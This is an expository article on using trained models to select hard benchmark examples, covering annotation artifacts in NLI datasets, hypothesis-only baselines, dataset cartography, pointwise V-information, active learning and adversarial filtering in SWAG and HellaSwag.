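# Selecting Hard Benchmark Examples with a Trained Model, and What It Does to Dataset Bias

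## Annotation artifacts and the idea of letting a model choose the examples

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of examples with recorded answers, on which researchers compare models. Some builders use a trained model, called a selecting model, to help choose the examples. They collect a first batch, train the model on it, and use its errors or uncertainty to decide which further examples to keep, annotate or rewrite. They do this to make the test set harder and to stop models from solving it through clues that its writers left by accident. The practice took hold in language research around 2018, when several groups showed how much such clues helped models score on the most popular benchmarks of the time.

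### Making a labelled benchmark

Most of that early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

Pairs of sentences that stand in these relations are rare in ordinary text, so dataset builders pay people to write them. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, hired about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to produce the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which contains 570,152 pairs. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals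 outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as examples. Workers therefore knew the label before they wrote the sentence. This is efficient because each caption yields one example per label, which keeps the three classes balanced.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people each chose a label. The gold label, which the benchmark records as correct, is the one that at least three of the five people chose. At least three agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%.

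In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. The matched test set uses the five genres found in the training data, and the mismatched test set uses the other five.

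### What writing to a label leaves behind

A worker who has to write a false caption quickly has little reason to be inventive. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one SNLI worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Another easy way is to write that the people in the picture are asleep, which rules out almost any activity.

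Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how far single words give the label away. For a word *w* and a label *l* they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of hypotheses containing the word that carry the label. With three balanced labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, on 52 occurrences, and "sleeping" scored 0.88 on 108.

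*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gave these patterns their usual name. An annotation artifact is a pattern, created by the way the data was collected, that makes it possible to guess the label without solving the task. Negation was the most visible one, but entailed hypotheses also tended to use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones tended to add purposes and causes. Both habits appear in the instructions' example about the dogs, which probably primed the workers. Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

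Annotation artifacts are a fault in the distribution of examples, where a word and a label occur together far more often than the task requires. Each example can still be correct, as "Nobody is in the field" does contradict a caption about dogs running there. An annotator who reads examples one at a time will rightly approve that pair and has no way of noticing the pattern.

### The partial-input baseline

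A partial-input baseline can detect annotation artifacts. It is a model given only part of each example, and if it scores above chance, that part contains clues to the answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. In NLI the natural choice is the hypothesis alone. Without a premise there is nothing to infer from, so unless the hypotheses contain clues, the model should do little better than always predicting the most frequent label.

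Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural sentence encoder. Their accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis only (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Hypothesis only (Poliak and colleagues; development sets for MultiNLI) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

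Guessing alone gets about a third of SNLI examples right, so 67% accuracy does not mean that two thirds of them reveal their labels. If each example reveals its label either completely or not at all, the share that do is roughly half the test set, which is still large given that these models were not doing the task.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten NLI datasets, and the hypothesis-only baseline clearly beat guessing the most frequent label on six. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses on request. The baseline gained nothing on the other four, including one whose builders generated the sentences by rule and used people only to judge them. Later evidence suggests that the difference comes from the request to write hypotheses rather than from hurried crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases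 in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86–96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on the human-written corpus. In GPT-4's training set of some 134,000 pairs, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times.

### Shortcuts, and what the baseline can miss

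An artifact matters for evaluation when a model can use it as a shortcut, a cue that lets the model score well on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned to classify them by location. A test set split off at random from the training data could not have exposed this shortcut, since it would have the same layout. An out-of-distribution test, collected independently of the training data, can expose it if its data does not share the cue.

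Finding a cue does not prove that models given the full input rely on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats this point for current evaluations. Gururangan and colleagues looked for such reliance by splitting the test sets into Easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. This gap is consistent with a model relying on artifacts, though the Hard part may also contain more examples that are difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

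A dataset can contain artifacts even when a model that sees only part of each input scores low on it. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the two together identified the label. A model that sees only one of the sentences can't beat chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. They found a milder form of this problem in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously failed. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children who face cameras in photo captions are usually smiling, which lets the classifier guess that the label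 is "contradiction".

With current models, a high score has also become ambiguous. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, the models used some shallow tricks but often reconstructed the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, from which one can infer that the question is about recycling and answer it. That takes knowledge the test was probably meant to measure. Models can also answer from memory. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice items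 in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, with no image. A text-only model that they trained on part of the test set learned almost nothing that helped on the rest, so GPT-4o's score mostly reflects prior knowledge rather than patterns in the questions. Answering without the image defeats the purpose of MMMU whether the model relies on prior knowledge or on patterns, but the benchmark's builder would fix the two problems differently.

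### Hard is not the same as unbiased

Benchmark builders use a model to select examples for two reasons, which most papers give together. One is that benchmarks become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to its ceiling and no longer differ reliably. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by its standard error to get R, and compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. They found that 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated. Years earlier, Williams and colleagues built MultiNLI partly because the best SNLI models were within a few points of human accuracy. Saturation need not result from a mistake, since on a valid benchmark it can simply mean that models have learned the task.

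The other reason is to remove shortcuts. If this works, partial-input baselines should fall towards chance, and models trained on the data should do better on out-of-distribution tests. Restored difficulty instead shows up as lower scores and a wider spread among the leading models.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents its method as an answer to both problems, and Lei, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *What is More Likely to Happen Next?*, set out to collect wrong answers that were "harder and less-biased". The assumption linking the two aims is that the examples a model finds easy are the biased ones. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, come closest to stating it outright. Their filter, AFLite, treats an example as undesirable when simple classifiers trained on other examples reliably predict its label. They argue, reasonably, that researchers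 who look for artifacts by hand find only those they can think of, while a model picks up whatever regularities the data contains, including ones no person would recognise.

But an example can be easy because it is simple. Going from "dog" to "animal" is a real inference, and an inference benchmark should contain some examples like it. Gururangan and colleagues raised this objection to deleting their own Easy examples. An example that the model gets wrong may be truly difficult, as the builder hopes, or it may have a wrong gold label, and the model's error looks the same in both cases. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, read 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B had got "wrong" and found room for interpretation in every one. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, in the extreme case, a careful human could score zero on a test set that consists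 only of a model's failures.

Difficulty can be scored one example at a time, but bias, as the negation words showed, is a property of the whole dataset. Removing the easy examples changes the dataset, sometimes for the worse. Suppose a builder deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no". The remaining hypotheses with that word are neutral or entailed, so the word again helps predict the label, this time by indicating that it is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore thought it might be better to balance artifacts across the labels than to try to eliminate them.

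A benchmark can also be both hard and biased, so a low score does not rule out bias. VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding of video with questions generated from templates, and the video model LLaVA-Video-7B scored only 36.7 on it. Brown and colleagues then trained that model on 10,000 further questions from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. One pattern the model could learn from the questions is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

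Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, concluded that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such a collection can entirely leave out skills that the task requires but the selecting model has already mastered. This is a strong objection to treating difficulty as the goal, but a weaker one to using a model to find candidates, if the builder then checks by other means why each was easy or hard.

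Dataset builders can use a model to select examples at several stages. In multiple-choice data, they can replace the wrong answers that the model rejects too easily. They can also remove whole items that it predicts too well, or train it on a first batch of annotations and use its uncertainty to choose which items people label next. Or they can run the model on examples as people write them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform for this, where annotators try to write an example that the model gets wrong and another person gets right.

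## Data maps and other scores of how hard an example is

To choose examples with a model, a builder first needs a score for how hard each one is for that model. Whether the trained model gets an example right is a crude score, because it sorts examples into only two groups and because large models end up fitting nearly all their training examples, even those with wrong labels. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) instead tracks how a model's predictions change during training and plots the result as a data map.

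### Building a data map

The method needs a labelled training set and a classifier. The classifier trains on the whole set for E epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data. After each epoch, the researcher records the probability that the classifier gives to every example's gold label. For an example with input x and gold label y, write p_e(y | x) for this probability after epoch e. The two coordinates of the map are

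confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p_e(y | x)

variability: σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (p_e(y | x) − μ)² ]

with both sums running over the E epochs. Confidence is the mean of the recorded probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. A model that firmly predicts the wrong label has low confidence in this sense, because only the probability of the gold label counts.

Three invented examples, followed over five epochs, show what the numbers look like:

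| Probability of the gold label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.958 | 0.032 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | Hard-to-learn |

The map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Easy-to-learn examples sit at the top left, hard-to-learn ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. The points form an arc because variability (σ) cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), which is small when the mean (μ) is close to 0 or 1. All three names describe the model's behaviour, so an "ambiguous" example may be clear to a person.

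Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to map four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, WinoGrande and QNLI. In WinoGrande, a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two candidates. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In all four datasets, most examples lay in the easy corner of the map. One easy example from SNLI pairs a description of a girl examining a rock with the hypothesis "Two men writing a draft of a speech".

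The regions have no fixed borders, so researchers rank the examples and take, for example, the third with the highest variability as the ambiguous group and the third with the lowest confidence as the hard-to-learn group. These groups can overlap. Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, mapped a Romanian inference dataset with 2,592 "contrastive" training pairs. All of these pairs fell into the hard-to-learn group, and 967 also fell into the ambiguous group.

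### Training on one region at a time

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new RoBERTa-large models on a third of the data at a time. They tested each model on held-out data from the same dataset and on an out-of-distribution test. For WinoGrande this was WSC, an older set of similar puzzles. For the two inference datasets it was a hand-written diagnostic set, and for QNLI a set with distracting sentences added to the passages. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, in distribution first and out of distribution second:

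| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Training on the most ambiguous third beat training on the full dataset on every out-of-distribution test and lost at most a point in distribution. The easiest third of WinoGrande scored 69.4, compared with 83.9 for a random third. Some of the ambiguous third's gains are small given the size of the tests. WSC has 424 items here, so its 1.6-point gain over the full data is about seven answers. The QNLI result is firmer because that test has 5,324 items and the ambiguous third beat a random third by 5.6 points.

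However, when the researchers trained a model on only the ambiguous part of WinoGrande and shrank it to 17% of the data or less, the model failed to learn and scored at chance. It could still learn from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples let the model learn, and it then scored higher in distribution than when trained on the random subset. Replacing too many examples lowered performance again.

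The hard-to-learn region has proved much less dependable than the table suggests. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) repeated the SNLI experiment on a small scale with DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa. The ambiguous third again did slightly better than a random third, 88.9% against 87.9%, but the hard-to-learn third reached only 58.6%, compared with 91.8% in the original study. On the Romanian data, a model trained on the hard-to-learn third was nearly useless. Yet *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found hard-to-learn examples the most helpful of all for models that generate sequences and must recombine familiar parts in new ways. Which region is worth keeping therefore depends on the model, the task and how clean the labels are.

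### Wrong labels in the hard-to-learn region

A model's confidence in an example's label can stay low because the label is wrong. In one hard-to-learn SNLI pair, the premise describes pedestrians walking down a street and the hypothesis is "The pedestrians are outside", but the gold label is "contradiction".

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how well the map finds such errors by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples and retraining the model. They chose these examples from the easy-to-learn region, where the original labels were probably right. After retraining, the flipped examples dropped to low confidence. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell flipped examples from clean ones using only confidence, and it made no errors on a balanced test. Using only variability worked much less well.

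They then ran this classifier on the original data. It flagged 31 of some 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the gold labels or the classifier's predictions. Of the flagged examples in the sample, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones.

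Low confidence is therefore a good way to find labels to recheck, but deleting the flagged examples unread would discard good data, since between a quarter and a third of them were fine. The flagged examples also make up less than 3% of SNLI, so we can learn little from them about the rest of its hard-to-learn third. And a model can have low confidence in a correct label because the label is rare. In the Romanian dataset, the contrastive and entailment pairs together make up under 7% of the training data, and all of them were in the hard-to-learn group, so deleting that group as noise would have removed two of the four classes.

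Some low-confidence examples have no single right label. On SNLI's development set, where five people labelled each pair, low confidence often went with disagreement among the annotators, and variability added little once confidence was known. Similarly, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that digit images whose human labels did not vary fell mostly into the easy-to-learn region. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found, using inference pairs with 100 labels each, that the spread of a pair's labels predicts how a model's loss on it changes during training.

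### From training examples to test items

All the selection experiments above measured what a model learns from the chosen examples, and none used those examples as a test. A good test item separates models that have an ability from models that lack it, and an example that is useful for training may not do that.

Part of the method does carry over to test sets. Examples in the easy corner will rarely separate models as strong as the mapped one, so a builder with little money for annotation can skip many of them. Rechecking low-confidence labels is even more valuable for a test set, because a model loses credit for a right answer whenever the label is wrong. The finding that training needs some easy examples does not apply directly, because models do not learn from a test. A test may still need easy examples for coverage, as Bowman and Dahl's objection to model-selected benchmarks implies.

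A data map describes examples the model has trained on, so the recorded probabilities partly reflect memorisation. Swayamdipta and colleagues had to add SNLI's development set to the training data in order to map it. An alternative is to train the model on other data and test it on the benchmark examples during training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) did this with 300 test examples from a dataset of human preferences between answers, recording the training step at which each model learned each example. The order in which the examples were learned was consistent over ten runs with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

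Difficulty scores for test items can also come from people. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) applied item response theory to 180 SNLI pairs, each with about 1,000 human answers. This statistical method from educational testing estimates an item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many respondents. These scores don't depend on a selection model, but collecting them for a whole pool of examples would cost far more than training one.

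### Pointwise V-information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed a score designed to work on held-out examples. It builds on the idea that a text can contain information a model can't use. Encrypting a film review, for example, removes none of the information about whether the critic liked the film, but makes it much harder for an ordinary classifier to tell. V-information measures how much the input helps the best model in a family V predict the label. The family might be all the classifiers one can get by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model.

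To score single examples, one fine-tunes two copies of the same model. The first, g, trains on the labels with every input replaced by an empty string, ∅, so it can learn only how common each label is. The second, g′, trains on the real inputs. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of a held-out example is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g[∅](y) and g′[x](y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the gold label. The result is in bits, and higher means easier. Averaging it over a held-out set gives an estimate of the dataset's V-information.

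If three labels are equally common, g gives each a probability of 1/3, and the first term is 1.58. If g′ gives the gold label a probability of 0.95, the PVI is 1.51 bits. If g′ gives it 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits, which means that the gold label was less probable with the input than without it. Strongly negative values often indicate wrong labels. Among the ten lowest-scoring items in a test of grammaticality, Ethayarajh and colleagues found several that they considered mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset records as ungrammatical.

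PVI can also measure artifacts, because one can recompute it with part of the input removed. With BERT, the average PVI for each of the three SNLI labels was between 1.06 and 1.31 bits on full examples and between 0.55 and 0.59 bits on the hypothesis alone, so the hypothesis alone provided about half of the information BERT could use. The premise alone provided almost none. Shuffling the words of both sentences preserved more than 90% of the usable information, although the benchmark is meant to test sentence understanding. The same calculation could help a benchmark builder decide why an item is easy. If its PVI is as high on the hypothesis alone as on the full input, the hypothesis probably reveals the label.

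PVI has two advantages over a data map for choosing test items. It scores items that the model has not trained on, and its unit allows comparisons between datasets. Predictions began to go wrong at around 0.5 bits on SNLI, MultiNLI and the grammaticality data. A data map, however, needs only one training run, and it separates examples on which the model's predictions vary during training from those it consistently gets wrong, which a single number can't do. PVI also requires some care about when to stop training. Over ten epochs on SNLI, the estimated V-information fell well before test accuracy did, because the probabilities that the models assigned to correct labels dropped before their predictions became wrong.

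### How far the scores depend on the model

An example's position on a data map depends on the model used to make the map. When Swayamdipta and colleagues redrew the WinoGrande map with BERT-large, it had a similar shape, but some examples moved to other regions. How much the choice of model matters varies by dataset. Between four models, the PVI values of examples correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammaticality data, where the models could use less of the information.

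Scores also change when the same model trains again from a different random start. On WinoGrande, confidence and variability each had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between five runs, so many examples could still change rank. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They averaged each of several difficulty scores over five runs, split the images into an easier and a harder half, and repeated this with another five runs. Depending on the score, 5–20% of the images changed halves. Scores varied more from run to run for harder images, which are the ones a benchmark builder is looking for.

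The choice of score mattered less. Most scores in the comparison, including average loss and how often the network "forgot" an image it had once classified correctly, largely reflected the same notion of difficulty. The choice of architecture had a clearer effect, and the scores of as few as eight images were enough to tell two types of network apart. This suggests that benchmark builders should spend computing time on several runs, and preferably several models, rather than on a more elaborate formula.

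### Unlabelled pools and unlearnable examples

Confidence, variability and PVI all require a gold label, which a builder does not yet have when deciding which items to send to annotators. The usual substitutes come from active learning, which studies how to choose the examples most worth labelling. The simplest picks items whose most probable label has a low probability. Another uses the entropy of the predicted distribution, −Σ p log₂ p. For three labels, predictions of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 bits, and an even split has 1.58 bits.

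High entropy can mean either that the model lacks knowledge or that the item has no clear answer. Disagreement scores are meant to separate the two. The best known, BALD, runs the model several times with different parts of the network switched off at random. It takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two runs give 0.9 and 0.1 for the first of two labels, the score is 0.53 bits, because each run is fairly confident but they disagree. If both runs give 0.5, the score is zero. WANLI, which introduced an inference dataset, instead adapted variability by computing it for every possible label and taking the largest value.

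None of these substitutes shows whether the model could learn the example at all. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mind Your Outliers!* how much this can matter in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. They tested eight active-learning strategies with five models on four datasets. Each model started with a labelled seed set and then repeatedly chose another 10% of the pool, and the researchers revealed the labels for each batch. The strategies almost never beat random selection, and some did worse.

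The researchers found the reason afterwards by drawing a data map with all the labels. Between 25% and 30% of the examples had low confidence and low variability, far too many to be labelling errors. The researchers read 100 of these from each of the two large datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In the first dataset, VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the image ("What is the first word on the black car?") or outside knowledge. In the second, GQA, they were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" when several things were, or needed more steps of reasoning than the models could manage. The active-learning strategies chose these examples first and moved on to learnable ones only as they ran out. After the researchers removed the half of the pool with the lowest product of confidence and variability, active learning needed only a third to a half as many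 labels as random choice. This identifies the cause but isn't a remedy, because the removal requires labels for the whole pool.

Someone building a test should treat these groups in opposite ways. A question about the word on a car is a fair item that models of the time failed, but any model that can read text in images would find it easy. The question about the shelf is a bad item for every model. Uncertainty scores don't separate the two, so someone has to read the questions to tell which is which.

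### Data maps for large language models

Drawing a data map requires training the model and reading its probabilities, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading commercial systems. Recent studies have therefore used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also had to change the formula, because a language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and the probability of the whole sequence shrinks as it gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) and *Hidden Cartographer* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) both replace the probability of the label with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this example. They then compute confidence and variability as before.

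Pandia and colleagues used five difficulty scores, among them confidence, variability and PVI, to choose training data for Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. On three sets of commonsense questions, training on random examples usually worked as well as training on the hardest ones, and often better. These tests were all in distribution, so the result does not contradict the out-of-distribution gains of 2020. They then selected from Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers, and tested OLMo 2 on separate benchmarks. When trained on the 1% of examples with the highest variability, OLMo 2 scored 7.5% on a set of hard reasoning problems, against 47.4% with a random 1%. With the top 5% by variability, it scored 49.7%, slightly above the 48.5% it reached with all the data. This pattern resembles RoBERTa's failure when trained on small ambiguous subsets.

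They explain this by how well the selected subset covers the full data. They clustered the training examples by the model's internal representations and compared how the subset and the full data were distributed across the clusters. The more the two distributions differed, the worse the trained model did, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Taking one random example from each cluster was the most reliable method on the reasoning problems and on a broad knowledge test, and taking the hardest example from each cluster did no better. The evidence is correlational and concerns training, but a test set chosen purely for difficulty could lose coverage in the same way.

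Qin and colleagues had more success with a different use of the map. Their score adds confidence and variability and subtracts a penalty for unusual values, so it favours examples that are learnable but not trivial for the model, and avoids the hard-to-learn corner. They also wanted to choose examples before paying for labels, so they first had experts label a random seed set and mapped it. They then trained a small predictor to estimate confidence and variability from the language model's internal state after it processes a question. Experts labelled the questions with the best predicted scores, and these labels improved the predictor for the next round. At the end, the researchers computed an exact map of all the labelled examples and used it to choose which ones to train on.

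With LLaMA 2 7B in medicine, this method labelled 30% of the pool, trained on 15%, and averaged 51.5%, against 48.6% for a random 15% and 53.1% for all the data. It also beat random choice in finance and law, although nearly all of the gain in law came from one of three tests. The prediction step added only 0.5 points in medicine, since labelling a random 30% of the pool and applying only the exact map still reached 51.0%. Having the model invent the missing labels worked poorly. One existing selection method averaged 34.0% with invented labels and 50.3% with real ones.

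## Replacing easy wrong answers in SWAG and HellaSwag

Difficulty scores rank existing examples, but a builder can also make a multiple-choice example harder by giving it better wrong answers. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering, in which a model chooses those wrong answers. SWAG has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". A wrong one is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". A machine wrote the wrong endings because people who write examples to fit a label leave artifacts, as they had in SNLI.

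### The filtering loop

Each question comes from two consecutive captions of one video. The first caption and the subject of the second form the context, and the rest of the second caption is the right ending. A language model then writes 1,023 other endings for the same context. For SWAG this was an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on books and then on video captions. Nine of its endings serve as the first set of wrong answers, and a loop improves the set:

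1. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the selecting model, here called the discriminator, on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. Run it on the 20%. A generated ending is easy if the discriminator scores it below the real one.
4. In each of these questions, replace two easy endings with unused ones that the discriminator scores higher.
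5. Repeat with a new random split until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

For example, if the real ending scores 2.0 and a current wrong answer scores 0.5, an unused ending that scores 1.7 can replace the wrong answer.

Testing on held-out questions makes the loop target patterns that carry over from one part of the dataset to another, as artifacts do. Zellers and colleagues call a dataset D of N examples adversarial for a type of model f if this average is high:

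I(D, f) = (1/N) Σ L(f₋ᵢ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the model trained on everything except example i, and L is its loss on that example. There are too many combinations of endings to try them all, so the loop approaches the highest value through small swaps.

The discriminator combined four simple models, which used an ending's length, its probability under the language model, its words, and the order of common words and parts of speech. Zellers and colleagues deliberately restricted it to such features because style should not reveal what happens next in a video. The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Fooling the part that used only length and probability was not enough to lower accuracy this far.

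### What the human check does

The loop does not check that the generated endings are actually wrong. If the generator produces a sensible ending, the discriminator may well score it above a silly one, and the loop will swap it in. Workers on Mechanical Turk therefore saw each context with the real ending and five generated ones. They rated every ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best.

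Workers ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time. In those cases the researchers kept the question and took its wrong answers from the generated endings that the worker had neither picked as best nor called gibberish. When too few usable endings remained, they added new candidates and asked again.

This check was fairly light, since a single worker judged each question after the first 1,000. Workers also rated a third of the generated endings as likely, so the right answer to many SWAG questions is only the best of several possible endings. Five workers voting together correctly answered 88 of 100 sampled questions.

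### BERT and the endings of SWAG

The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested, a neural NLI model called ESIM with ELMo word representations, scored 59.2%. Chance was 25%. A model that used ELMo and saw only the endings reached about 43%, which was already a warning sign. They wrote that subtle artifacts probably remained.

SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018) reported that its larger model, BERT-Large, scored 86.3%, slightly above the 85.0% of the one expert who had taken the test and slightly below the five workers' score.

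Much of this score did not depend on the context. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on the endings alone and got 70.0%, compared with 80.9% when they included the context. They also found repeated words and other signs of machine writing in the wrong endings that had survived the filter.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports further tests with a stronger BERT. It scored 86.7% on intact questions, 74.8% on the endings alone, and 60.4% on the endings alone with their words in random order. Even the last score was higher than ESIM's on intact questions. Picking the right ending without the context can take real knowledge, because some endings are absurd in any context. But little of that knowledge can apply to words in random order, so the 60.4% score suggests that the endings written by people and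 by the LSTM differ in vocabulary.

Training on SWAG also transferred poorly. In *CODAH* (2019), a BERT trained only on SWAG scored 41.3% on commonsense questions that people had written to fool a model. A BERT trained on other CODAH questions reached 67.5%, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the low score.

### Machine text and human text

The cause is how SWAG was built. In about 77% of its questions, including all those used for testing, a person wrote the right ending and a machine wrote the wrong ones. In the rest, the right ending is a machine-written one that a worker preferred to the real one. A model can therefore learn to judge whether a person or a machine wrote an ending instead of what is likely to happen, and either approach fits most of the training labels. Here the artifact comes from the generator rather than from annotators.

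More filtering can't remove a pattern that all the candidate endings share. To test this, Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering loop in 2019 with BERT-Large as the discriminator. Its accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's LSTM, but dropped below 30% on endings from GPT, OpenAI's first transformer language model. The generator therefore limited how far filtering could lower the discriminator's accuracy.

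A better generator creates the opposite problem, because the endings it writes as wrong answers may be true. Zellers and colleagues found this problem while building HellaSwag, which uses GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the discriminator. Its questions come from video captions and WikiHow how-to articles. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions, which is about chance, but people scored only 60%. On the WikiHow questions, where GPT wrote two sentences instead of one, BERT scored 41.1% and people scored 93.5%. Longer endings give the generator more chances to make a mistake that people notice, but they also help the discriminator. With three-sentence endings, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Zellers and colleagues called the workable range between too short and too long a "Goldilocks zone".

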